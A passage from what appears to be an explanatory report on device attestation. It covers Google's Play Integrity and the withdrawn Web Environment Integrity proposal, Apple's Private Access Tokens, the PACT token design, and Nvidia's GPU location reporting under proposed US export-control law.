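The comparison doesn't show that Play Integrity prevented the other 800. Elliott did not define unauthorized use, which could include unpaid copies of games as well as theft from bank accounts. The two groups of apps also differ in other ways. MacDonald and Herwig found code that detects altered systems in 86 percent of banking apps that called Play Integrity, but only 52 percent of those that did not. Some of the reduction may be due to such defenses, or to companies taking security more seriously in general.

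Google warns developers that large-scale abusers also commonly obtain valid verdicts from genuine phones and pass them to bots running elsewhere. To help detect this, it offers developers a count of the verdicts their app has requested on each phone in the past hour. A phone with more than 50 standard requests falls in the highest category, but an attacker could avoid this by spreading the requests over more phones.

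Google advises developers not to rely on Play Integrity alone. It suggests collecting verdicts at first without acting on them, to see how many customers a rule would affect. Developers can then respond in stages, for example with a limit on transfers or an extra identity check. A bank that followed this advice could let a GrapheneOS owner see an account balance but ask for more proof before a large payment. Google also says that Play Integrity itself doesn't block anyone, because each developer decides what to do with the verdict.

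### How many apps refuse altered phones

MacDonald and Herwig measured how many Android apps contain the code needed to request a verdict from SafetyNet or Play Integrity. They downloaded 125,421 apps from a research archive in April 2025 and searched them for text that the two services leave behind, even after a developer has disguised the code. No study has counted how many apps turn away owners of altered phones, but this one came closest.

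| Category | Apps | Contain either service | Contain Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a million downloads | 69,312 | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 9.2% | 2.0% |

About three quarters of the banking apps with any attestation code contained only SafetyNet, which Google had already shut down. MacDonald and Herwig inferred that these apps either didn't need SafetyNet's verdict for important functions or let customers in when no verdict arrived.

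These figures may overstate or understate how often owners are refused. An app may contain the code but never run it, or may collect verdicts without refusing anyone. The researchers could not see whether a bank refuses a phone, because the bank decides that on its own server. An average across apps also counts a large bank's app the same as one that few people use. The study identified banking apps by the word "bank" in their internal names and government apps by the prefix "gov.", so about 82 percent of the government apps were American.

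Reports from owners show which kinds of app refuse them, but not how often this happens. devtake's *GrapheneOS hardware attestation monopoly enabler* reports that GrapheneOS's list of such apps starts with government services, including Australia's myGov and Brazil's gov.br. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) mentions banking apps and the social network X.

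In 2026, Volkswagen's app stopped letting some car owners who use GrapheneOS control their cars, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Volkswagen told them that the app "relies on security-relevant system components and certified Android standards". These owners had already bought their cars, so they couldn't avoid the requirement by choosing another brand.

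### Europe's identity wallets

The dispute became political when governments adopted the same checks. EU countries are introducing digital identity wallets, which are phone apps that let people prove their identity or age. The European Commission published a sample wallet that enforced Play Integrity. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, users asked the developers in February 2025 to remove the requirement because it shut out alternative operating systems and older phones.

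A similar argument began that July over the EU's age-verification app, whose published plans included Google's and Apple's checks. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a user urged the developers to drop the plan.

The European Commission answered that EU law leaves the choice to each country. In an August 2026 letter, *EU Digital Wallet and Digital Sovereignty feedback*, an official wrote that neither the law nor its technical framework requires or recommends any particular company's service. A wallet provider must verify that each copy of its app is authentic and uncompromised, and it may use hardware key attestation to do so. The official described the sample wallet as a demonstration with no regulatory weight.

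National governments nevertheless chose Google's service. In June 2026, *European digital ID wallets are gift Google and Apple*, by the Dutch research organization Waag, reported that the Netherlands and Italy used Play Integrity unconditionally. Waag also wrote that the EU framework recommended Play Integrity, but the Commission's letter contradicts this. In *Question regarding Android App Attestation*, a user quoted documentation stating that the German wallet would not work without Google Play services, and asked why key attestation wasn't enough.

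The question was reasonable, since Google's *How Android Strongbox and Open Standards Enable the Future* presents hardware key attestation as the first step in protecting a digital credential. That October, *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, a statement to the German parliament by Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) for the digital-rights group epicenter.works, warned that the planned wallet could become a gift to Big Tech. Part of the statement is about offering the wallet on devices without Big Tech software.

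Switzerland, which is outside the EU, took the other route. In the Swiss Confederation's *swiyu wallet* (2025), the government explained that it had originally planned to use Play Integrity. It objected to the extra data the service might collect, the state's dependence on Google and the exclusion of people without Google's services. It decided instead to check four things itself:

- The bootloader is locked, and either the manufacturer or another trusted signer has signed the system.
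- The system and its security updates are recent enough.
- The hardware attestation is valid, and nobody has revoked its keys.
- The app carries the government's signature.

The government also planned to offer the app outside Google Play. Its list would still exclude owners whose altered systems lacked a trusted signature, but owners using a recognized alternative system would no longer need Google's approval.

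Another Swiss government app, the login service AGOV, began supporting GrapheneOS in December 2026. *Behörden-Login AGOV unterstützt jetzt auch GrapheneOS* (Steiger, 2026) reports AGOV's explanation that GrapheneOS publishes its security requirements for phones and states how long each phone will receive updates. Hardware attestation also lets AGOV check that nobody has altered the operating system. These reasons are a better answer to a bank's objection to an unfamiliar system than GrapheneOS's own claim to be more secure.

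### Complaints to competition authorities

Waag argued that Play Integrity clearly violates the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies, or "gatekeepers", use their power. In its view, Google treats systems it hasn't licensed as security risks and pushes owners toward its own app store. Google can correctly reply that the service is optional and that any developer may use key attestation instead. But a developer who wants the easier service has to accept Google's list of approved systems.

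In *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*, one owner posted the Commission's response to their complaint. The Commission said it was assessing the company's compliance in general and would take the information about GrapheneOS into account, but it announced no investigation of Play Integrity.

Other action against Google concerned different practices. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, and five other organizations filed a formal complaint that Google's preinstalled apps are hard to remove. In 2026 the European Commission told Google how to give rival AI assistants access to Android features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* concluded that this decision handed some control back to Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly through the decision's treatment of system integrity. No competition authority appears to have ruled on Play Integrity by early December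 2026.

That November, GrapheneOS also accused Google of pressing phone makers not to work with the project (WinFuture, *Sicheres Android*, 2026). It said Google did this through the licenses that makers need for Google's apps (Schmidt, *Motorola verlangt 1.899 Euro für GrapheneOS trotz Google-Hürden*, 2026). The claim came shortly before GrapheneOS was due to launch on a Motorola phone. If the claim is true, Google was limiting which phones could run the system at all, which is a more direct restriction than a failed check.

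Opponents of Play Integrity also disagree about what should replace it. Some European developers of alternative Android systems are building a shared service called Unified Attestation, which Galaxus' *Banking wallet and NFC payment* described as at an early stage. GrapheneOS called for a boycott in March 2026 because the service would let phone companies decide which systems pass. It preferred that each app's server check the hardware directly.

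### Why protest had less effect

Palladium needed new PCs and rewritten programs, so customers and software companies could stop it by not adopting it. Play Integrity needed neither, because phone makers have had to include hardware attestation since Android 8 and Google could change the service without waiting for app developers. When Google tightened the rules in May 2025, every app that already used the service moved to the new verdicts automatically.

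Many developers never separately decided to adopt Play Integrity. Of the 7,323 apps in which MacDonald and Herwig confirmed Play Integrity code, 2,393 had it only in components from other companies. More than half of all the apps they examined at this stage included Google's Firebase Authentication, a ready-made sign-in component. A developer who used it to add a login page could get attestation code as well.

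Refusing altered phones also costs a company very little. In the earlier shop example, if three of the 1,000 customers use an alternative system and all three leave, the shop loses $150 a year. Attestation would be worth that loss even if it prevented only a few hundred dollars of fraud. Critics of trusted computing had predicted this kind of pressure, but it didn't develop on PCs because too few of them could attest.

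Nobody took responsibility for the overall result. Google said that developers decided whom to refuse, Volkswagen pointed to certified Android standards, and the Commission left the wallets to national governments. When Google proposed bringing attestation to web browsers in 2023, opponents could attack one public document, but on phones they faced thousands of separate apps. GrapheneOS's guide asks its users to write to each developer and leave reviews. AGOV's change in December 2026 let them use one Swiss login app, but their banks could still refuse the same phones.

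## Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal of 2023

Web Environment Integrity (WEI) would have let websites request attestations from visitors' devices, as Android apps already could. Four Google engineers described the idea in April 2023, and Google withdrew it that November without releasing it.

*Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko et al., 2023) opens with the difficulty websites have telling people from bots. Advertisers want to pay only for ads that people see, social networks want to detect fake accounts, and banks want to know whether a login comes from their own software or from malware that imitates it. Many sites look for bots by fingerprinting, or collecting details such as a device's fonts and screen size. These details can also identify a visitor across sites, so Wiser and colleagues hoped to replace them with a signed verdict that revealed much less.

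On May 8, Wiser (2023) announced the planned prototype in *Intent to Prototype*, a notice to the developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Brave are built. The first version would work only on Android, in Chrome and in WebView, a component that displays web pages inside other apps. According to Chromium's *Web Environment Integrity (WEI)*, a note kept with the source code, the Android version got its verdicts from Google's Play Integrity. Google would therefore have made the browser and run the verifier, and it also owned some of the largest websites that might rely on the verdicts.

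### From page request to verdict

Suppose a social network wants to check that a bot isn't opening a new account.

1. The sign-up page calls a new browser function and supplies a "content binding", a piece of text that describes this particular request.
2. The browser adds the site's domain name, hashes the result and passes the hash to the verifier.
3. The verifier judges the device and signs a token of about 500 bytes that contains the hash and its verdict.
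4. The page sends the token to the social network's server.
5. The server decides whether it trusts this verifier, checks the signature, the token's age and the hash, and then acts on the verdict.

As with Play Integrity, the hash would tie the token to one request. The token would contain the verifier's name and its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. Wiser and colleagues had not decided whether to add finer grades of trust, the name of the browser, or a signal that would let sites limit the number of requests from one device, but they ruled out a unique device number.

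They also planned several privacy protections. Browsers would keep tokens for different sites separate, so that two sites couldn't compare them and recognize a visitor. Verdicts would have only a few possible values, such as low, medium and high. Owners could reset the data behind their tokens and opt out of verifiers they distrusted. Other protections were still research topics, including a way to stop a verifier from colluding with websites to track people. When the draft specification appeared in July, a commenter in Wiser's thread noticed that its section on privacy concerns was still marked "TODO".

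### The holdback

In this exchange, a site could refuse every visitor who has no token. Wiser and colleagues listed browsing without attestation among their goals, and their main idea for protecting it was a holdback, in which devices able to supply a token would withhold it for a small random share of visitors. The site could not distinguish these visitors from people who had opted out or whose devices could not attest. In a reply to critics, reposted as *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*, a Google engineer suggested a rate of 5 or 10 percent and said the aim was to keep WEI from becoming "DRM for the web".

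Suppose a site receives a million legitimate visits, all from devices that can attest. If the site blocks every visit that lacks a token, it will turn away 50,000 of them under a 5 percent holdback and none without a holdback.

The holdback matters most when few owners are unable to attest. If 3,000 of the million visits come from such owners, a site could block them and lose little traffic. With the holdback, it would block 52,850 visits, nearly 18 times as many, and most of the complaints would come from people with ordinary phones. The device would keep withholding tokens from the same site for a long time, so these people couldn't get in just by reloading the page.

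Sites could still use the tokens for statistics. Suppose bots without tokens make another 200,000 visits to the first site. The site receives 950,000 tokens. If it knows the holdback rate, it can calculate that a million visits came from devices able to attest and 200,000 did not. But it can't tell which of the 250,000 visits without tokens came from bots. It could let visitors with tokens skip its CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, and show the puzzle to everyone else.

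Wiser and colleagues were not sure they wanted a holdback, in which a site would sometimes get no answer. Their survey of possible uses had found several important ones that required an answer every time. A site that sometimes got none would have a reason to continue fingerprinting, the practice they were trying to replace. In the thread, Wiser added that bots could omit the token and pass as visitors whose tokens had been held back. Anti-fraud companies had already indicated that a holdback would make WEI less useful to them.

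Rick Byers, one of the engineers who approve new features for Chromium, suggested a holdback that would start fairly large and shrink if the evidence showed benefits and no harm. He doubted that attestation could ever be certain, because an attacker could connect a bot to an approved device in place of its screen, keyboard and mouse. He also pointed out that bots could already hide among people whose browsers didn't support WEI, and asked what would happen to anyone who wanted to build a new browser. Wiser replied that this problem might make holdbacks necessary, but he hoped for a better technical solution and did not commit to a holdback.

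EFF expected many sites to accept the loss of a few visitors, and the earlier example of the shop supports this. With a 5 percent holdback, the shop would lose 50 customers, worth $2,500 a year, but attestation would save it twice that in fraud. The shop would gain by requiring tokens as long as the holdback stayed below 10 percent.

EFF warned that a site could also tell people to reset their browser data until they got a token. If each reset gave them a new 95 percent chance of getting one, one reset would cut the 50,000 blocked visits to 2,500, and a second to 125. EFF also saw a conflict of interest, because Google would help set the rate at which tokens were withheld. A low rate would let Google authenticate more ad clicks and charge more for them, while a high rate would mainly help competing browsers.

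Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, told his former colleagues in July to "retract this proposal". He thought a holdback would remove WEI's small security benefit and still fail to stop sites from excluding browsers.

Like Owner Override, the holdback was supposed to protect owners by keeping relying parties uncertain. An override means that a good attestation may be false, whereas the holdback leaves good attestations reliable but means that a missing one could have several explanations. An owner with an altered phone could use an override to get past any site's check. The holdback would help that owner only if the site decided to admit everyone without a token, and the owner would have no control over the holdback rate. The holdback's advantage was that Google could have introduced it through software, while Owner Override required chip makers to change the TPM.

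### Sites that choose the visitor's browser

In 2003 Schoen warned that trusted computing would let others "pressure you to hand some control over your PC to someone else". One of his examples, as the Linux news site LWN summarized it, was a web server that communicates with only one browser. Attestation would stop other browsers from passing as that one.

Twenty years later, Wiser and colleagues described almost the same danger. They wrote that if sites knew exactly which browser a visitor had, some might refuse browsers they disliked "for any reason". Yoav Weiss, another of Chromium's reviewers, considered the browser's name the riskiest part of the token. Browsers built on Chromium often have to identify themselves as Chrome for some sites to work, and a signed name would stop them from doing so.

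The engineers had considered letting verifiers approve browsers by published criteria. The developer of a new browser would then have to persuade a few verifiers instead of every website, but someone who changed one line of a browser's code might still need a company's approval to use the web.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal in July. In a statement quoted by It's FOSS, Mozilla argued that any browser that implements the common standards is automatically part of the web. It also doubted that the holdback would work. Brave's chief executive, Brendan Eich, said his company would leave WEI out of its browser, according to gHacks' *Brave Browser won't support Google's Web Environment Integrity API* (2023). Snyder wrote for Brave, in *Web Environment Integrity*, that the proposal would move power from users to large websites, including Google's own.

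If a browser maker refused to support Web Environment Integrity, sites that demanded tokens would have to turn away more people, but the refusal could not protect its users from those demands. Mozilla had given in to similar pressure in the 2010s, when video services wanted browsers to include DRM software and other browser makers agreed. It added the software to Firefox rather than lose users who wanted to watch films.

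Owners of modified phones already had experience with apps that required attestation. Lauren Liberda, a developer who had full control of an Android phone, wrote in the thread that its banking apps disabled some functions, Snapchat blocked logins and the McDonald's app would not start. Liberda feared that WEI would bring the same restrictions to websites. Another commenter suggested that Google would earn more trust if it first solved the problems that attestation had caused on Android.

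Google's engineers replied that WEI would attest to the device, not the browser, and that people could still modify their browsers, block ads, use developer tools and install accessibility software. Byers wrote that it would be unacceptable to lock people with altered devices or unusual browsers out of important parts of the web, and that the open question was whether WEI could reduce fraud without doing so.

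### What a trusted device can prove

If the token attests only to the device, it gives the website little information about what the visitor is doing. Eric Rescorla, who was at Mozilla when it accepted DRM for video, made this argument in *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* on Educated Guesswork. As with Play Integrity, an attacker could use one approved device to collect tokens for bots running on other machines.

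If one phone can obtain ten tokens a second, it can supply 864,000 a day. If the verifier limits each device to 100 a day, an attacker needs 8,640 phones to match that. A limit therefore makes large attacks more expensive, but it must be high enough for people who browse a lot.

A limit does not stop someone from cheating in a game, because a cheater needs only one device and a few tokens. To detect cheating, the token would have to cover the browser, its settings and its extensions. Firefox has hundreds of settings. A site could not rely on such a token and also accept any modified browser, so Rescorla did not believe the assurance that extensions would be unaffected. He expected the greatest pressure to come from advertising. Many sites already try to turn away visitors who block ads, and a token that covered the whole browser would let them demand proof that a visitor had no ad blocker.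 Wiser and colleagues had not proposed this use, but Rescorla thought they hadn't clearly ruled it out.

This objection holds whatever Google intended. A token that did not cover the browser would give sites limited protection, and they would have good commercial reasons to ask for one that did.

EFF accepted that attestation might reduce fraud and cheating, but objected that websites would be solving their own problems by taking away owners' ability to send a false description of their devices. A browser's description of itself is voluntary, and privacy tools often send a plausible but wrong one so that sites can't identify people who decline to answer. EFF did not want to ban attestation. It suggested that voting machine vendors could use it to check their machines, and human rights workers could use it to let a trusted expert look for spyware on their devices.

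### Why Google withdrew the proposal

By late July, the developers were receiving threats as well as criticism, and people had published personal information about them. Byers advised the team to ignore any forum that tolerated such abuse. But he also wrote that the proposal did not yet meet Chromium's minimum standard and that he would not approve it. Even a limited public trial in Chrome needed approval from reviewers like him.

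At about the same time, an article falsely claimed that the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards, had written a feedback document on WEI, and Wikipedia repeated the claim. Moon (2023) replied on the group's mailing list that it had done nothing official about the proposal. Berjon (2023) suggested that the mistake might have started when a privacy task force used WEI as an example to test its draft principles, without intending to review it. Google had stated in its May notice that it had not yet asked the group for a review.

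Philipp Pfeiffenberger, one of the four engineers, gave the fullest account of the withdrawal at a W3C meeting that September. According to the minutes, W3C's *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023), he said feedback had shown the holdback "didn't go far enough". Neither browser makers nor users had an incentive to maintain it, and users could override it. Google was therefore no longer exploring WEI for the web. Wiser and colleagues had thanked Nick Doty of the Center for Democracy and Technology for identifying users' concerns. At the meeting, Doty objected to any suggestion that these worries were new, saying people had raised them before.

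On November 2, Wiser announced that Google had considered the feedback and would no longer pursue the proposal. The team archived its documents and promised to remove all WEI code from Chromium.

Protest explains the end of WEI better than it explains the end of Palladium, because WEI faced few of Palladium's practical obstacles. Phones already had the hardware, and a website could have requested a token with a few lines of code. The public debate also reached people who could stop the project, and some of them agreed with the critics.

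Google kept a narrower version, the Android WebView Media Integrity API, which provides similar attestation only for web content that an app displays through WebView. Google tested it with partners in early 2024 and had opened it to all developers by the end of that year. Wiser and colleagues had argued in the original proposal that WebView needed fewer restrictions because the app around it could already request more detailed attestations directly. Security Boulevard's *VICTORY* (2023) called even this narrower version problematic.

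On an altered phone, a video service could refuse to play a clip inside another company's app but still play it in the browser, where the service can't request the attestation. However, Byers wrote in a November reply to Wiser that Android browsers might eventually need device checks to receive content that was available to apps and to Apple's mobile browser, Safari.

### Apple's Private Access Tokens

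Safari already had such a check through Private Access Tokens, which Apple had introduced in 2022 to little protest. The tokens let a site accept a visitor without showing a CAPTCHA. Apple checks the device, and a separate company, called the issuer, signs the token. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, helped develop the system.

The issuer uses a blind signature, which lets it sign a number without seeing it. In a toy example, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33.

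1. The phone chooses 5 as its token number and 2 as a secret blinding number. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7.
2. Once Apple has vouched for the phone, the issuer signs the 7 by raising it to its secret power. The result, 7⁷, leaves a remainder of 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its blinding number, 2, and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5.
4. The phone gives the site 5 and 14. The site calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is good.

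The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the site sees 5 and 14. Even if the two companies compare their records, they can't match the numbers, because a phone with token number 10 and blinding number 16 would also have sent 7. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the issuer's secret.

The site learns that Apple approved some device, but not which one. Each token works once, and each device gets a limited supply, so an attacker can't use one phone to get tokens for an unlimited number of bots. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) credits the system with protecting privacy and showing that such limits work. But blinding hides only the number, and Mozilla warns that the company that checks the device and the issuer could still track people if they colluded.

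Wiser and colleagues had considered this design for WEI and rejected it. Because the tokens are completely masked, a site can't tell the verifier that a particular device was a bot, or that the verifier rejected a real person. They believed a verifier would need such feedback to keep up with attackers. WEI would therefore have let someone inspect a limited number of attestations, which would have reduced privacy somewhat.

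Apple's design hides the owner's identity but gives the owner no more control over the device. Apple decides which hardware and software qualify. An owner who replaces the operating system cannot choose another company to vouch for the device or tell the site that the system is unchanged. Mozilla objects that a token shows its holder is "locked into Apple's rules" for acceptable software. Rescorla judged the tokens "also bad, but not as bad as WEI", because they vouch for the device but not the browser.

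Apple's smaller share of the browser market also helps explain the muted reaction. Claburn, quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), called Apple's tokens arguably less worrying than WEI for this reason. A site that required them would turn away everyone without an Apple device, so most sites could only use them to make access easier. Other devices were, in effect, a holdback far larger than 5 percent. That holdback would have shrunk if Chrome had offered compatible tokens on Android and Windows.

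Distrust of Google also contributed to the opposition. Alex Russell, a Microsoft engineer who also reviews Chromium features, reminded critics that Apple was already doing what they feared. Daniel Shumway, another participant in the thread, agreed that Apple's tokens deserved more opposition than they had received. He thought people watched Google more closely and had a chance to object because Google discussed features in public before releasing them.

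### Limits for people and AI agents

At the September 2023 meeting, Pfeiffenberger proposed a more modest aim. A site would learn only that a visitor was within a limit, such as a certain number of requests a day. The limit would have to be tied to something attackers can't cheaply duplicate, such as an approved phone, but he wanted a system that would work even for someone who had unlocked the phone's bootloader. Other participants suggested government identity documents. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla worried that sites would find further uses for these documents and might eventually demand that visitors be citizens of particular countries.

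AI has made the problem harder since then. Mozilla reported in June 2026 that bots solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Many people also use AI agents that browse on their behalf. A site may want to admit an agent booking one person's train ticket and block a program copying every page, but it often blocks both because it can't tell them apart. WEI would have helped little, because an agent using an approved browser on its owner's approved phone would pass the same check as the owner.

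At a W3C workshop in May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare, Chrome's developers and others began sketching an alternative that requires no attestation, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). An organization that already knows a person, such as a VPN company with a paying subscriber, gives that person's browser tokens called endorsements. When the subscriber visits a news site, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from whoever manages the site's limits, usually the site itself. The site learns that one of the organizations it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

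The credential contains a hidden counter. The site can raise the allowance if the visitor behaves well, or lower it or refuse to renew the credential if the visitor starts copying thousands of pages. It can do this without reading the counter or recognizing the visitor. Visitors without endorsements would face a CAPTCHA or a login page, as they do now. An owner could run any operating system or browser, because none of these checks examines the visitor's software.

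Hiding the source of an endorsement makes attacks cheaper. Suppose a site accepts endorsements from a VPN company, whose subscriptions cost $5, and from an email provider, whose accounts cost an attacker 10 cents each. Every new credential allows 20 page views. To copy a million pages, an attacker needs 50,000 credentials, which would cost $250,000 through the VPN company but only $5,000 through the email provider. The site can't give the VPN's customers a larger starting allowance without revealing that they are the VPN's customers, so it has to set everyone's allowance low enough to limit attackers who use the email provider.

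Mozilla also saw a danger of new gatekeepers, because a site that can't tell which organization vouched for a bot may trust only a few well-known ones. Mozilla proposed collecting encrypted reports that would show how much abuse came from each organization's users without identifying anyone. If several sites shared one service to manage their limits, a person who lost access at one site would also lose it at the others.

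An AI agent could use the system with its user's credentials, in which case any abuse would reduce the user's own allowance. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent could issue endorsements, and each site could decide whether to accept them. In June 2026 the designers still had to work out many details and analyze the system's security and privacy before they could submit draft standards.

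## Nvidia's chips: from optional to required location reporting

Banks and websites use attestation to learn what software a device is running, but the US government mainly wants to know where AI chips are. It has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep evading the rules. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have the computing power of one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

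Much of the dispute concerns Nvidia, which designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their GPUs. On November 30, 2026, it announced that some customers would have to use the software to show where their chips were.

### What the chip signs

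Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia owns 1,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and installs a small program called an agent on each of its servers. When Nvidia released this monitoring service in May 2026, it explained that the agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud, where the GPUs' owner can view them on a dashboard. The agent can't change how the GPUs run. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so owners can check what it collects.

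The agent also has each GPU attest to its firmware and configuration once a day, or whenever the owner asks. The GPU signs measurements of both with a key that Nvidia has certified. Nvidia's attestation service then checks the measurements against Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or fail.

A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and has the firmware Nvidia expects. The Malaysian company can use this result to find a failed update or an intruder. If US export officials rely on the same service, the company becomes the party they suspect. In both cases Nvidia makes the chip, sets the reference values and runs the verifier.

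Nvidia says the signature covers only the GPU's own measurements. The other readings come from the agent, which runs on a server the owner controls. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, but offers only monitoring on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

| Information | Source on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Source on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered | GPU's signature | No attestation |
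| Temperature, power use and errors | Agent's report | Agent's report |
| Location | Estimate | Estimate |
| Who is renting the GPU | No information | No information |

### Estimating location from delay

The GPU's signature identifies the chip but not its location. Nvidia introduces Fleet Intelligence in its documentation as a tool for inventory, integrity and health monitoring, without mentioning location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system assesses location from server telemetry and communication delay.

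The delay in a GPU's reply limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In the usual design, a computer at a known location (a landmark) sends the GPU a random number. The GPU signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply over fiber after 2 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 200 kilometers each way, so the GPU is within 200 kilometers. A reply from a GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, but the reply would still take at least 17 milliseconds.

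An owner can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so a quick reply proves that the GPU is nearby. A slow reply could come from a distant GPU or a congested network. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the think tank IAPS, developers could probably build a software-only system of this kind soon and fairly cheaply.

The proof depends on the signature, because without it an owner could have a computer in Singapore reply in place of a GPU in Shenzhen. Nvidia doesn't mention timing in its description of attestation, so it isn't clear whether Fleet Intelligence combines timing with attestation. If the system times only the agent's messages, an owner could make a GPU in China appear to be in Malaysia by running an altered agent in Malaysia and forwarding the GPU's genuine signed measurements to it.

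The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, put the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fiber, 20 miles adds about a third of a millisecond to the round trip. Checks that accurate can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not central Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, or two data centers in the same town.

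Even perfectly accurate location data would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The dashboard would show the same location in either case.

### Chips that never enroll

Suppose the Malaysian company installs 900 of its GPUs and sells the other 100, still in their boxes, to a smuggler. Fleet Intelligence correctly shows 900 genuine GPUs in Malaysia. It has no information about the other 100, because nobody installed the agent on a server that contained them.

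To notice the gap, someone has to compare the enrolled GPUs with a list of the GPUs that Nvidia sold. IAPS suggested combining location checks with a central registry of chips, which would supply that list. But a legally held GPU may also fail to report because it is in storage, broken or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet. Suppose that is true of 2 percent of 100,000 legally held GPUs, and smugglers have another 100 that don't report. Officials would then have 2,100 GPUs to look for, of which only one in 21 is smuggled. Waiting would narrow the search, since few companies leave a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars unused for a year.

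Google's engineers had hoped the same ambiguity would protect owners on the web, where the holdback would have meant that a token could be missing for many reasons. On AI chips, this ambiguity protects smugglers as well as owners with a good reason for staying offline.

A bank can refuse a customer whose phone sends no attestation, but a GPU keeps working without sending one. Even so, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders in June 2026 that data centers built with smuggled chips would fail because they need trusted software, networking and continuing support, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). Yet if the estimate of 450,000 chips is even roughly right, many buyers expected to manage without Nvidia's help. A government could deter owners from withholding attestations by requiring GPUs to stop working without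 a valid license, but Nvidia has firmly opposed building in remote controls of that kind.

### The Chip Security Act

Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who had designed chips as a particle physicist, was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

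The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced that May, focused on tracking chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced a version on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* summarizes it, Cotton's bill would require "chip security mechanisms" in advanced AI chips before export. These could include export certificates, periodic server check-ins to verify location, and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorization.

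None of these mechanisms is required to switch a chip off. But CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* pointed to a clause that would authorize other, unspecified mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective the commerce secretary approved. A future secretary might try to use that clause to require an off switch.

Supporters wanted to close a gap in enforcement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports to allow, but Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said it has no reliable way to know where chips go afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Burga and cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers took more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. BIS also has very few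 people and little money for the work, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Location checks could help the agency decide where to investigate.

Around the time the bill was introduced, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. The White House was more concerned, and Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reported that it was also considering location tracking.

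The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main requirement. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require a mechanism on exported chips that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be location checks by computer or periodic audits at the owner's site. Rehman objected that the deadlines were longer than in the 2025 version and that "periodic" didn't mean "random". An owner who knows the audit dates can move the evidence beforehand.

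The choice of mechanism also protects some honest owners. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, pointed out that audits would work for companies that keep their GPUs offline. Those companies would admit an inspector occasionally but would not have to run software that reports to an outside server every day.

### China's H20 inquiry and the Clipper Chip

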